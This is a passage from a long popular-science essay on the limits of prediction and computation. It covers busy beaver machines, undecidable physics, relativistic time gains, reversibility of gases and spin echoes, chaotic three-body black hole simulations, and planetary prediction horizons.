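as BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* records. To build this number, start with a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of the second is the number of tens in a third. The third tower is the lower bound on S(6). The universe's budget of 10^120 operations is of no use against such numbers. Dividing even 10↑↑4 by 10^120 removes only 120 of its digits.

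Yet mxdys proved that this machine halts. The five-state champion shows how such a proof can work. It keeps returning to a simple pattern on the tape that depends on a single number x, which starts at 0. By the next return, x has changed according to its remainder after division by 3:

- remainder 0: x becomes (5x + 18)/3
- remainder 1: x becomes (5x + 22)/3
- remainder 2: the machine halts

So fourteen short calculations, instead of 47 million steps, take x from 0 through 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416 and 7,366 to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

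The six-state champions have the same structure, as Shawn Ligocki, who briefly held the record in 2022, explains in a comment on Scott Aaronson's article *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. The five-state machine multiplies x by about 5/3, the 2022 champion raises a number to a power, and the 2025 champion applies tetration. Nobody can write out the resulting numbers, but proving that these machines halt requires only their remainders. For example, 2^n leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3 if n is even and 2 if n is odd, so 2^(10↑↑4) leaves a remainder of 1 because 10↑↑4 is even. An observer inside the universe can therefore prove that a machine will halt even when no computer in the universe could run it to the end.

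### Where proofs run out

BusyBeaverWiki lists 1,303 six-state machines that nobody had proved either to halt or to run forever by 30 October 2026. Each has run for at least 10^13 steps without halting. The best known is Antihydra. It effectively starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It adds 2 to a tally for each even number, subtracts 1 for each odd number, and halts if the tally ever falls below zero.

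If even and odd numbers came up as randomly as coin tosses, the tally would be around 500,000 after a million numbers, and the chance that it would ever fall below zero from there would be less than one in 10^100,000. Antihydra therefore almost certainly runs forever, but this argument treats the sequence as random when it is completely determined. Quanta Magazine reports that the question of whether Antihydra halts is closely related to the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1.

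Mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics from the axioms of set theory known as ZFC. A Turing machine can list everything that follows from ZFC and halt if it finds a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

Aaronson reports a machine of this kind with 643 states. The February issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) describes a 372-state machine for which Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot settle whether it halts. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a 192-state machine that halts only if an alternative set theory called New Foundations contains a contradiction. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw had already proved from other axioms that New Foundations is consistent, so that machine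 never halts. Stronger axioms can settle whether a machine halts when weaker ones cannot, but every consistent system leaves some machines unsettled.

An observer inside the universe also needs a proof short enough to write down. Every program that halts can be proved to halt, because a record of its run is a proof. But some short programs that halt have no proof of reasonable length. If a formula gave the maximum length a proof could need, one could solve the halting problem, which is impossible, by checking every proof up to that length.

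### When memory is finite

No physical copy of the six-state champion could finish, because it would run out of tape. On L cells of tape, a six-state machine has at most 6 × L × 2^L configurations, counting the symbols on the tape, the position of the head and the internal state. A machine that halts never repeats a configuration, because it would then repeat the same steps forever. A run of T steps therefore needs at least roughly log2 T cells. For the champion, that is far more than the 10^122 bits the universe could hold.

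Like a finite deterministic universe, a finite deterministic machine that never halts must eventually repeat a state, so whether it halts is decidable. A machine with N bits of memory, counting everything that affects its behaviour, has 2^N possible states. We can therefore always determine whether it halts by running it and counting its steps, because if the count passes 2^N, the machine will never halt.

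The method quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. At a billion steps a second, a machine with 64 bits could take 585 years to go through all its states. With 400 bits, enough to store 50 characters of text, a machine has 2.6 × 10^120 states, more than the number of operations the universe could have performed. A machine with 10^90 bits, the universe's memory if gravity isn't counted, has about 10^(3 × 10^89) states. Counting the steps also takes about as much extra memory as the machine has, so a computer can't apply the method to a system that includes itself, a difficulty related to Wolpert's limits on prediction.

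These numbers are upper limits, and a finite machine may be easy to predict without running it. For example, suppose a 400-bit counter starts at zero, adds one at each step and halts when it overflows. It goes through all its states, but we can see immediately that it will halt after 2^400 steps.

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) describes how undecidability disappears in a finite system and returns in an infinite one. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had argued that in evolution nobody can say in advance which variables will matter, let alone what values they will take. Palessandro tests this idea on a model with an infinite row of hidden bits and one visible bit. The hidden bits never change. At each step the system either copies one of them into the visible bit or sets the visible bit to 0. Predicting the visible bit requires knowing a hidden bit only if the system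 will copy it.

In one version the system copies the hidden bits in order, so every one of them will eventually matter. The other version runs every possible program, interleaving their steps, and copies the nth hidden bit when the nth program halts. The nth bit therefore matters only if the nth program halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every n, even though anyone can calculate the state of the system at any given time.

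If the system has finitely many states, an observer can follow it until it repeats and list every bit that affected its behavior. Palessandro points out that this may take more time, memory or energy than anyone has, so in practice it may still be impossible to describe a finite system in advance.

Just listing the possible simplified descriptions of a system also soon becomes impossible as the system grows. Each description groups together states that it treats as the same. The four states of two bits have 15 possible groupings. The 128 states of seven bits have more than 10^150, though most of these would be useless.

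### An undecidable property of matter

Physics also has undecidable questions about infinite systems. The spectral gap of a material is the energy difference between its lowest state and the next one up. Physicists call a material gapped if this difference stays above some fixed amount however large a piece of it is, and gapless if it shrinks towards zero as the piece grows. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell, from the forces between neighbouring particles, whether a material is gapped. They showed how to turn any Turing machine into a flat grid of particles whose lowest-energy state encodes the machine's run. Whether the grid is gapped depends on whether the machine halts.

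Any finite piece has a finite list of energies, so its gap is computable in principle. A direct calculation for 400 two-state particles involves a table with 2^400 rows, but a large enough computer would find the answer.

Finite pieces can still be misleading about the infinite material. If the encoded machine halts after a very long run, a piece too small to contain the whole run behaves as if the machine never halted. The gap would behave differently only in larger pieces, and no formula can give the required size in general, for the same reason that no formula can bound S(n). If the encoded machine were the six-state champion, every piece that could fit into the universe would be too small.

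An engineer with a real sample would not be misled, because the sample has a gap set by its own size. The undecidable question is about an idealised, infinite material, and the proof uses particles with many internal states and specially designed forces that nobody has found in nature.

### Looking for a faster way than running

Exhaustive search can settle every question about a finite machine, so an internal observer is limited by whether a faster method exists. A version of Turing's argument shows that no method can predict every program much faster than running it. Suppose a program F could always determine whether a program n characters long, given its own text as input, halts within 2^n steps, and that F took less than half that many steps. One could then build a program that runs F on any text it receives and does the opposite of what F predicts. Given its own text, this program would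 halt well within 2^n steps if F predicted that it would not, and run forever if F predicted that it would. Either prediction would be wrong, so F cannot exist.

Zwirn and Delahaye cite a related theorem that limits how much time can be saved by replacing a universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine, with a faster one. Apart from constant factors, the saving is at most about the square of the logarithm of the running time.

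These results cover all programs, whereas Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility concerns particular systems. His main examples are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Starting from one black cell, calculating the first n rows takes about n^2 updates.

Some of these rules have a shortcut. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Suppose the cells in row n are numbered from the left edge, starting at zero and skipping every second cell, since those are always white. Then cell k is black exactly when n has a 1 in every binary position where k does. For a cell in the millionth row, this means comparing 20 binary digits instead of making 10^12 updates.

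Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, whose rows look random, or for rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved can run any program. Zwirn and Delahaye call a system irreducible if every program that calculates its nth state for all n must, along the way, produce data from which all earlier states are easy to calculate. They proved that no program can predict such a system substantially faster than the best step-by-step simulation. They left open whether rule 30, rule 110 or any other specific system meets the definition.

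The definition has to cover every n because, for any single question, some program prints the right answer. For Antihydra, either "print yes" or "print no" is correct, though nobody knows which. The finite version of Turing's argument has the same problem, because F could contain a table of answers for all programs up to some length.

A claim that nobody in the universe could answer a particular question can therefore mean that no known procedure finds the answer within the universe's computational limits, but not that no short program outputs it. A proof that no procedure exists has to cover a family of questions, and it may not rule out a table that answers all the ones small enough to matter.

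### Borrowing time from relativity

If a program takes too long to run, an observer might try to make time pass faster for the computer. According to relativity, a traveller who accelerates ages less than someone who coasts between the same two events. An observer who travelled for 40 years at a steady acceleration equal to Earth's gravity would give a coasting computer about 900 million years to run before they met.

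General relativity seems to allow an infinite gain in computing time. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, a computer can travel along a path on which its clock runs forever, while an observer sees the whole path after a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if it halts. If the observer has received no signal by the end of that time, the program never halts. This setup would solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do.

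In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Leron Borsten and Hyungrok Kim argue that quantum effects prevent this. Let α be the computer's running time divided by the time τ that passes for the observer. If neither can survive energies above E, they find that over long times

ln α / τ ≤ (a number of order 1) × E/ħ

In flat space the limit comes from the Unruh effect, in which an accelerating observer feels heat radiation whose temperature rises with the acceleration. For an observer who can survive temperatures up to T, ln α is at most πkTτ/ħ.

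This rules out an infinite gain, but finite gains can still be enormous. An observer who could survive a thermal bath at room temperature and an acceleration of about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared could in theory gain a factor of 10^120 in about two trillionths of a second. The limit is much lower in a universe dominated by constant dark energy, where α levels off according to Borsten and Kim's formulas. With the event horizon at 17 billion light years, the same observer would gain at most a factor of about 10^32, and one who accelerated at Earth's gravity would gain at most a factor of about 18 billion.

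A large α shortens the observer's wait but gives the computer no extra operations. Each step still takes energy and matter, so the universe's limit on computation still applies.

Borsten and Kim also examine two well-known Malament-Hogarth spacetimes. In anti-de Sitter space, which has negative energy density, a light signal can return from infinitely far away in a finite time, so a computer that accelerates outwards could send back the results of an endless calculation. But Unruh radiation would hit the computer throughout. A particle energetic enough to destroy it is extremely unlikely to arrive at any given moment but certain to arrive eventually. The computer's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can survive, which leads to a limit of the same form.

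The other example is a rotating black hole. Someone who falls in reaches an inner horizon within a finite time and, on the way, can receive signals from the whole infinite future outside. But black holes lose energy as radiation. Keeping one from evaporating would take a surrounding bath of radiation at its own temperature, which would eventually destroy a computer waiting outside. A single fall could still exceed the limit, because a fast enough observer reaches the inner horizon in an arbitrarily short time. Borsten and Kim rule out only repeated falls, arguing that the inner horizon burns up anyone who tries to cross it. Their argument relies on an unproven principle of quantum gravity. They also exclude an observer made purely of information, who could travel as a light signal and for whom no time would pass.

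Infinite running time alone would not solve the halting problem. A computer with N bits of memory can pass through at most 2^N states before it halts or starts repeating itself, so solving the problem would also require unlimited memory, but the universe can hold at most 10^122 bits.

### Undecidability and the simulation claim

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues drew a much larger conclusion from undecidability, that the universe cannot be a simulation. They argued that any complete theory of physics based on axioms and algorithms would be subject to Gödel's theorem and related results, so it would leave some truths about the universe out of reach. In their view, describing reality fully would then take a "non-algorithmic understanding", which a simulation could not provide because every computer simulation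 follows an algorithm.

A reply, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), objects that this confuses what someone can prove about a system with what a computer has to do to run it. A simulation only has to calculate the next state from the present one, not determine whether something will ever happen. John Conway's Game of Life (1970), a grid of cells with simple rules, is an example. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any phone can run the game. Likewise, nobody has proved what Antihydra will eventually do, but each of its steps is easy to calculate.

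Undecidability would rule out a simulation only if physics required solving an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. The reply points out that nobody has shown any physical process to do this. Roger Penrose has suggested that gravity makes quantum states collapse in a way no algorithm can reproduce, and if experiments confirmed it, Faizal and Krauss's conclusion would have a real basis. Their argument from Gödel's theorem still wouldn't support it, because every question about the future of a finite, deterministic universe is decidable.

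## Running a gas and three black holes backwards

Because Newton's laws are reversible, a film of two billiard balls colliding also obeys them in reverse. To find where the planets were a century ago, an astronomer can reverse their velocities in a computer and run the calculation forwards for a hundred years.

Yet many processes never run backwards on their own. Suppose a thin wall divides a one-litre box in half, with air at twice normal pressure on the left and a vacuum on the right. When someone removes the wall, the air fills the box in about a millisecond and never gathers on the left again. This illustrates the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. In 1876 the physicist Josef Loschmidt pointed out that this is puzzling, because Newton's laws permit the reverse motion just as readily. If every molecule reversed its velocity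 at the same instant, each would retrace its path, and all the air would return to the left half.

Ludwig Boltzmann answered Loschmidt's criticism of his theory of gases by counting the ways molecules can be arranged. The box contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of finding them all on the left is one in 2^(2.5 × 10^22), a number with more than 7 × 10^21 digits. Nearly every arrangement of the molecules looks like evenly spread air. Arrangements that would send the air back exist, but they are extremely rare, and a slight disturbance turns them into ordinary ones.

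Boltzmann's counting explains why gases don't unmix by chance. It doesn't settle whether an observer inside the universe could work out from the present state where the molecules were a second ago, or send them back there. A process is effectively irreversible if the laws of physics allow it to run backwards but no such observer could compute the reversal or bring it about.

### A litre of air

An air molecule is about 0.37 nanometres wide. At room temperature it moves at about 470 metres a second and flies about 66 nanometres between collisions, so it collides about 7 × 10^9 times a second. If a calculation misplaces the point where two molecules touch by a small distance d, the angle at which they bounce apart will be wrong by about d divided by the molecule's width. After 66 nanometres of flight, the molecule will be about 180 times d away from its calculated path, so each collision multiplies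 the error by roughly 200.

Suppose an observer knows every position to within one Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, about 10^20 times smaller than a proton. After 11 collisions, or 1.6 nanoseconds, the error has grown to a third of a nanometre, nearly the width of a molecule. From then on, a molecule in the calculation may hit the wrong neighbour or miss altogether. If the error kept growing at the same rate, it would be wider than the box after 15 collisions, or about two nanoseconds.

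Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, reaches a similar result with more cautious numbers. He estimates that a molecule collides 5 × 10^9 times a second and that an error grows about 300-fold per collision, but he assumes only tenfold growth because short flights and some kinds of collision make errors grow less. At that rate, an error of one Planck length reaches the width of a molecule after 25 collisions, or five nanoseconds.

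Following the gas for a second, in either direction, takes many more digits. Each collision uses up about 2.3 decimal digits, so the 7 × 10^9 collisions each molecule has in that second use up 1.6 × 10^10 digits for every number in the starting data. Each molecule has six such numbers, three for position and three for velocity, so the whole litre would need about 8 × 10^33 bits, roughly 400 times the memory of Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop. In total, the molecules collide about 9 × 10^31 times. Working out one collision with 16-billion-digit numbers takes perhaps 10^14 operations, so all of them take about 10^46 operations.

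The universe's limit of 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits is far more than this requires. The universe could even store the roughly 4 × 10^51 bits needed to follow the litre for 13.8 billion years. The precision of the data runs out long before the computing capacity does. A position in metres that is accurate to the Planck length has about 35 decimal places, and nobody knows of anything in nature that the other 16 billion decimal places would describe.

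### The pull of a distant electron

Even perfect data about the box would not be enough, because matter elsewhere pulls on its molecules and nothing can block gravity. In 1978, the physicist Michael Berry imagined leaving out the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe, and asked how many collisions it would take for the omission to spoil a prediction about a molecule on Earth.

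Accounts of Berry's answer differ. Davies's *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* gives 12 collisions, and Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* gives 60. Palmer (2023) reworked the calculation in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* and found about 50 for the electron and about 30 for a butterfly flapping its wing in the Andromeda galaxy. Berry also considered billiard balls. Callahan (2007), in *The billiard ball example*, quotes the writer Nassim Taleb's version, in which the ninth impact depends on the gravity of someone standing beside the table and the 56th on the electron.

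These answers can be checked against the figures for air. An electron 46 billion light years away accelerates a molecule by about 3 × 10^-94 metres per second squared, which moves it about 3 × 10^-114 metres between one collision and the next. If errors grow 200-fold per collision, this shift reaches the width of a molecule after 45 collisions. But the electron pulls on everything in the box almost equally, and only the difference between its pull on one molecule and on the next affects the collisions. The shift caused by that difference takes about 60 collisions, or nine nanoseconds, to reach the width of a molecule. Davies's figure of 12 looks too low, since it would require each collision to multiply an error by about 300 billion.

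### Where quantum uncertainty enters

Quantum mechanics spoils the prediction much sooner than the electron does. The more sharply defined an object's position is, the less sharply defined its speed, and the uncertain speed spreads the position out again as time passes. The best compromise for an object of mass m over a time t leaves its starting position uncertain by about

√(ħt/2m)

Givental applies this formula to a comet. For a molecule of air between two collisions, it gives an uncertainty in position of 0.4 nanometres, about the width of the molecule, so even the next collision is uncertain. Knowing positions to within a Planck length would have been enough to follow the gas through 11 collisions, but speeds cannot be known equally well at the same time.

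Heavier objects start with much less uncertainty, and chaos has to amplify it before anyone could notice. Givental estimates that the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS has a minimum uncertainty of about 10^-16 metres. Distant stars deflect it slightly every 20 million years or less, and each deflection multiplies the uncertainty by about seven. After 30 deflections, or about 600 million years, the uncertainty is as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

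None of this removes Loschmidt's puzzle, because the quantum state of an isolated gas also evolves by a reversible law. Running the gas backwards means reversing its quantum state instead of a set of exact paths, and experimenters have done this for small systems.

### Echoes in the laboratory

In 1950 Erwin Hahn discovered the spin echo. Many atomic nuclei act as tiny magnets, called spins, and in a magnetic field they turn like tilted spinning tops. A radio pulse can start them turning in step, and together they give off a detectable signal. The field is slightly stronger in some places than in others, so some spins turn faster. The spins fall out of step, and the signal disappears. In the standard version of the experiment, a second pulse after a time t flips the spins over. This puts the fast ones behind the slow ones by exactly the lead they had gained. After another interval t they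 are in step again, and the signal returns.

Hahn's spins hardly affect one another, so his echo doesn't require reversing collisions. In 1970 Won-Kyu Rhim, Alexander Pines and John Waugh produced an echo in a crystal of calcium fluoride, where neighbouring spins interact strongly. A strong radio field changed the average effect of these interactions to minus half its usual value, so the spins ran backwards at half speed and a signal that had died away came back. In the 1990s Horacio Pastawski, Patricia Levstein and colleagues in Argentina tried to perfect this kind of reversal. The echo still faded with time, at a rate that seemed to depend mainly on the spins' own interactions and hardly on the remaining errors in the reversal.

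In 2005 David Pine, Jerry Gollub and colleagues put small plastic beads in a very thick liquid between two cylinders, then turned one cylinder forwards and back. After a small turn, every bead returned to its starting place. After a turn larger than a certain threshold, the beads ended up somewhere else, although the equations for such a thick liquid are exactly reversible. This happens because beads that pass close to one another amplify tiny disturbances.

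In October 2025 researchers at Google reported an echo experiment on Willow, a quantum chip, using up to 65 of its qubits. They applied a long sequence of gates, disturbed a single qubit, and then applied the inverse gates in reverse order. Without the disturbance, the qubits would have returned to their starting state, apart from hardware errors. By measuring another qubit, they could therefore tell how far the disturbance had spread. In the most demanding version they made the round trip twice, so that different ways of spreading could interfere. A measurement took 2.1 hours, and the team estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need 3.2 years to calculate the same result.

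In all these experiments the system itself ran backwards, so nobody had to calculate its past. Running a system backwards requires control over every important interaction. Google's researchers could apply the inverse of each gate because they had chosen the gates. No one knows how to reverse the velocities of 10^22 colliding molecules or make their collisions run in reverse.

### Does the second law depend on the observer?

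James Clerk Maxwell suggested in the 1870s that the difference between useful and wasted energy depends on who wants to use it. A being who could follow each molecule and catch it at the right moment would not regard any energy as wasted. For the litre of air, the waste can be calculated. Pushing the air slowly back into the left half of the box with a piston takes at least kT ln 2 of work per molecule, or about 70 joules in total, enough to lift a bowling ball a metre. Erasing one bit per molecule, enough to record which half of the box each molecule is in, takes at least the same amount of work.

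In 2023 Stephen Wolfram proposed that the second law arises because observers can compute much less than the systems they observe. A system with reversible rules starts in a simple state and soon looks random. The present state still encodes the simple start, as an encrypted text encodes its message. But if the system is computationally irreducible, recovering the start takes about as much computing as the system has done. Observers with much less computing power cannot do this, so they cannot distinguish the state from a random one.

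In 2025, Anthony Munson, Nicole Yunger Halpern and colleagues made a related idea exact by calculating how much work a machine needs to reset a set of qubits to zero if it can apply only a limited number of gates. Suppose a long circuit has scrambled qubits that all started at 0. A machine that can run the whole circuit in reverse resets them without producing heat. One that can apply only a few gates has to reset them as if they were random, which takes up to kT ln 2 of work for each. The work required depends on a quantity that Munson and colleagues call the complexity entropy, which falls as the number of permitted gates rises.

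Critics object that entropy rises whether or not anyone is trying to compute something. The philosopher David Albert has ridiculed the idea that milk mixes with coffee because of what anybody knows. A simple model by the mathematician Mark Kac also shows that a system can spread out without being hard to predict. Balls sit at n places around a ring, all white at first. A tenth of the gaps between places, chosen at random, carry a marker. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise and switches between white and black if it crosses a marker. The excess of white balls shrinks by about a fifth per step, and the ring soon has roughly equal numbers of each colour.

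Yet Kac's ring has an easy shortcut, because a ball's colour depends only on whether it has crossed an odd or an even number of markers. After 2n steps every ball has crossed every marker twice, so all the balls are white again. Bricmont uses the ring to defend Boltzmann's explanation, which relies on counting arrangements, not on chaos or an observer with limited powers.

Mathematicians have also come closer to deriving the second law from collisions alone. In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived Boltzmann's equation for a gas, which has a direction in time, from hard spheres that obey Newton's reversible laws. Their result holds for a very dilute gas whose molecules start out almost independent of one another. Givental wonders whether physicists should instead add dissipation, an effect like friction, to the equations of motion to account for the physical uncertainty of real paths.

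All these accounts need the gas to start in an unusual state, such as all on one side of a wall, and none explains why the universe began with low entropy. Wolfram's proposal and the complexity entropy are better understood as explaining why observers cannot undo an increase in entropy. Even that explanation is incomplete for the litre of air, because an observer with unlimited computing power would still lack the starting data and the means to reverse the molecules.

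### Three bodies that cannot find their way back

Three bodies are enough to produce the same difficulty. Two stars follow simple orbits around each other forever, but the motion of three similar stars is usually chaotic. They swing around one another until one escapes and leaves the other two as a pair.

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, tested how precisely one has to calculate such a motion to reverse it. They released three equal masses from rest at the corners of each of 1,212 differently shaped triangles. They followed the motion until one body escaped, then ran it backwards for the same length of time. With exact arithmetic, the three bodies would have returned to their starting positions. The program stored each number with 1,024 bits, or about 300 decimal digits.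 They repeated the experiment with the tolerance e, the error they allowed in the calculation, set at different values from 10^-6 to 10^-70. An average run took about seven hours and the longest took a month.

Earlier work had suggested that about half of such systems were irreversible however long the computer ran. Boekholt and colleagues found that more accurate arithmetic did help, but very slowly. The share f of systems that failed to return followed the law

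log10 f = 0.029 × log10 e + 0.15

| Tolerance e | Share of systems that fail to return, by this law |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 95 per cent |
| 10^-16 | 49 per cent |
| 10^-30 | 19 per cent |
| 10^-51 | 5 per cent |
| 10^-70 | 1.3 per cent |

At a tolerance of 10^-16, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, the calculation fails to reverse half of all systems. Each further halving of the share of failures takes about ten more digits, because some systems amplify errors far more than others. A calculation with tolerance e can reverse a system only if the system multiplies small errors by less than about 1/e over its lifetime, and a few systems multiply them by more than 10^70.

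Boekholt and colleagues then applied the law to three black holes, each with a million times the Sun's mass, about one parsec apart. A parsec is 3.26 light years, or roughly 10^51 Planck lengths. A displacement of one Planck length is therefore a relative error of 10^-51, and the law gives

log10 f = 0.029 × (−51) + 0.15 = −1.33

so f is about 0.05. Up to 5 per cent of such triples would not return to their starting positions after a disturbance of one Planck length, and Boekholt and colleagues call them "fundamentally unpredictable".

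Bodies released from rest are a special case, because real triples usually rotate. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, 2023) describes simulations of 12 sets of 2,048 triples with different amounts of rotation. Rotation increased the chaos, although the researchers had expected it to do the reverse by keeping the bodies farther apart. Rotating triples last longer, which gives errors more time to grow, and the longest-lived ones can also amplify errors faster. The share of unpredictable black hole triples rose to about 30 per cent. The share was higher for smaller systems, up to about half for three grains of dust, because a Planck-length error has less far to grow before it reaches the size of the system.

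### Islands of order

Many triples are not chaotic. Trani, Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos*, ran a million simulations of a single body falling towards a pair, changing only the pair's tilt and its position along its orbit. They coloured each starting point by which of the three bodies escaped. About 37 per cent of the map consisted of smooth regions where neighbouring starting points had the same outcome, whereas a completely chaotic system would have produced a random mix of colours. In other versions of the experiment the share ranged from 28 to 84 per cent. Motion in these regions is simple because the three bodies break up after meeting only once.

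Trani and colleagues then enlarged a part of the map that looked entirely chaotic, and found thin stripes of order inside it. They enlarged it 14 times, by a factor of five in each direction each time, and kept finding stripes. They then enlarged it by another factor of 2 × 10^41, so that the whole map covered differences in position of about one Planck length. Neighbouring starting points now differed by 1/320 of a Planck length, and the map still contained both order and chaos.

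If three black holes start in a chaotic region, a disturbance smaller than a Planck length can determine which one escapes, but in an ordered region it changes almost nothing. These results don't show how often real triples are predictable, because that depends on how the triples form.

The mixture does not continue indefinitely for every starting arrangement. Parischewsky, Ceballos and colleagues (2021), in *Chaos in the vicinity of a singularity in the Three-Body Problem*, studied three equal masses that start close to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that they nearly collide at its centre. The chaotic patches shrank and then disappeared as the starting positions came closer to the exact triangle. When the researchers added corrections from general relativity, pairs of bodies merged and the fine detail disappeared, so they declined to draw conclusions about the Planck scale.

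### What "fundamentally unpredictable" can mean

The calculations behind the 5 per cent use Newton's law of gravity, which is only approximate for black holes. Boekholt and colleagues estimate that the three holes come no closer to each other, on average, than a few thousandths of a parsec, where Newton's law is still a good approximation. But relativity changes the forces there by about one part in 30,000, which is tiny by astronomical standards but far larger than one part in 10^51. Real black holes would therefore not follow the simulated path, although their motion would probably also be chaotic under a more exact theory.

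The Planck length is a weak basis for a fundamental limit. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to matter at that scale, but no experiment has shown that it is the smallest possible distance. Ordinary quantum uncertainty is a firmer basis. Over a million years, the formula √(ħt/2m) gives a black hole of a million solar masses a minimum uncertainty in position of about 3 × 10^-29 metres, nearly two million Planck lengths. With that starting error, the fitted law gives 7 per cent of triples as unpredictable instead of 5. The conclusion that some triples are unpredictable therefore doesn't depend on what happens at the Planck length.

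In practice, other stars disturb the black holes far more than quantum effects do. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart calculate that a star like the Sun, a thousand parsecs away, shifts the orbits by about 30 metres. A triple has to amplify that shift only 10^15 times to become unpredictable, and between 49 and 77 per cent of black hole triples do so within the age of the universe. An observer could in principle include that star in the calculation, but would also need similarly accurate data on billions of others.

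Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2022) go further in *The paradox of infinitesimal granularity*, reporting that about 10 per cent or more of rotating triples are sensitive to relative errors as small as 10^-70. They then appeal to speculative theories in which quantum states collapse at random without anyone measuring them. If such collapses happen, they would keep disturbing every triple, and chaos would make time's direction irreversible on astronomical scales. The simulations show how far a random disturbance would spread, but they provide no evidence that the collapses happen.

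The unpredictability is also limited to individual triples and does not extend to large groups of them. Boekholt and colleagues compared how long their 1,212 triples lasted at the crudest and the finest tolerance. Individual triples often had completely different lifetimes, but a statistical test showed no significant difference between the two sets. Portegies Zwart and Boekholt had already named this kind of agreement *nagh Hoch*, from the Klingon for "similar appearance". Trani and colleagues found the same when they repeated 100,000 runs with a tolerance 10^17 times finer, which changed the share of runs in which each body escaped by less than 0.5 per cent.

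Formulas used in place of simulations are less reliable, because they assume that chaos mixes everything thoroughly. For the three masses that Trani and colleagues used, one such theory predicted that the lightest body would escape in 64 per cent of cases, but it escaped in only 43 per cent of the simulations. The theory agreed much better with the simulations once they left out the islands of order.

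None of these systems comes near the universe's limit on computation. Eighteen numbers describe the positions and velocities of three bodies, so even a triple that multiplied errors by 10^100 would need only a few thousand bits of starting data, and a single computer could follow it. Like the gas, the triples are limited by data rather than computation.

### Missing knowledge or missing digits

Most physicists have held that in classical physics every molecule has an exact position and a future fixed by the laws, and that chaotic systems are unpredictable only because observers don't know enough digits. Nicolas Gisin and Flavio Del Santo disagree. Sen and Del Santo (2026) explain in *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* that classical physics is deterministic only if its starting data are infinitely precise. Most real numbers have infinitely many digits that no program could produce,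 but Gisin and Del Santo assume that a finite region of space can contain only a finite amount of information.

In their version of classical physics, the first digits of a position are definite, but the later ones do not yet have values. Each undecided digit has a propensity, an objective tendency to take one value or another. In a chaotic system such as Bricmont's digit rule, the undecided digits gradually come to affect the system's behavior, and they must then take definite values. More than one future would be possible, although the equations of motion are unchanged.

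Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) likewise argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that determinism in classical physics is a convenient idealisation that physicists have assumed but never shown to be true. Givental, who draws the widest conclusion, thinks the mechanical world has neither a single fixed future nor a guaranteed definite past, because errors also grow when one runs the equations backwards.

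The two versions make the same observable predictions, as Sen and Del Santo acknowledge, so no experiment on a classical system can decide between them. The choice depends on how convincing one finds the assumption about finite information. A limit on information does not obviously imply a limit on digits. A qubit can carry only one readable bit, yet quantum mechanics describes its state with continuous numbers. Gisin and Del Santo also have to explain when and how an undecided digit takes a value. Sen and Del Santo concede that this question is unresolved, like the corresponding one about quantum measurement.

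Quantum mechanics gives a molecule of air no exact path, so the traditional view that it has one we simply don't know is wrong in detail for a real gas. The missing digits alone don't settle whether the future is open, because that depends on whether the chance in quantum measurements is real, and physicists disagree about this. Whichever interpretation is right, chaos amplifies small quantum uncertainties to a visible size.

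### How far back the planets can be followed

The planets are chaotic too, but on a much longer timescale, since the Lyapunov time of the inner planets is about 5 million years. Suppose the largest acceptable error is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, 1.5 × 10^11 metres, and the starting error is one Planck length. The error-growth formula then gives the horizon of the prediction, the time for which it stays useful:

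horizon = 5 million years × ln(1.5 × 10^11 / 1.6 × 10^-35) ≈ 530 million years

The Sun should keep shining for about another 5 billion years, so even with data of this quality we could predict only about a tenth of the planets' future and reconstruct a similar share of their past. Quantum uncertainty shortens the horizon further, to about 375 million years, because over several hundred million years the position of an object with the Earth's mass is uncertain by at least about 4 × 10^-22 metres.

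Errors in the planets' positions grow tenfold every 11.5 million years, so a calculation covering 5 billion years would need only about 430 more digits per number. A laptop could store those digits, and the calculation would be easy, but no instrument could measure the starting positions that precisely.

A faster way to calculate would not help either, as a simple chaotic rule shows. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4x(1 − x), over and over. This rule has a shortcut, a formula that gives the result after n steps directly:

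x after n steps = sin²(2^n × arcsin √x)

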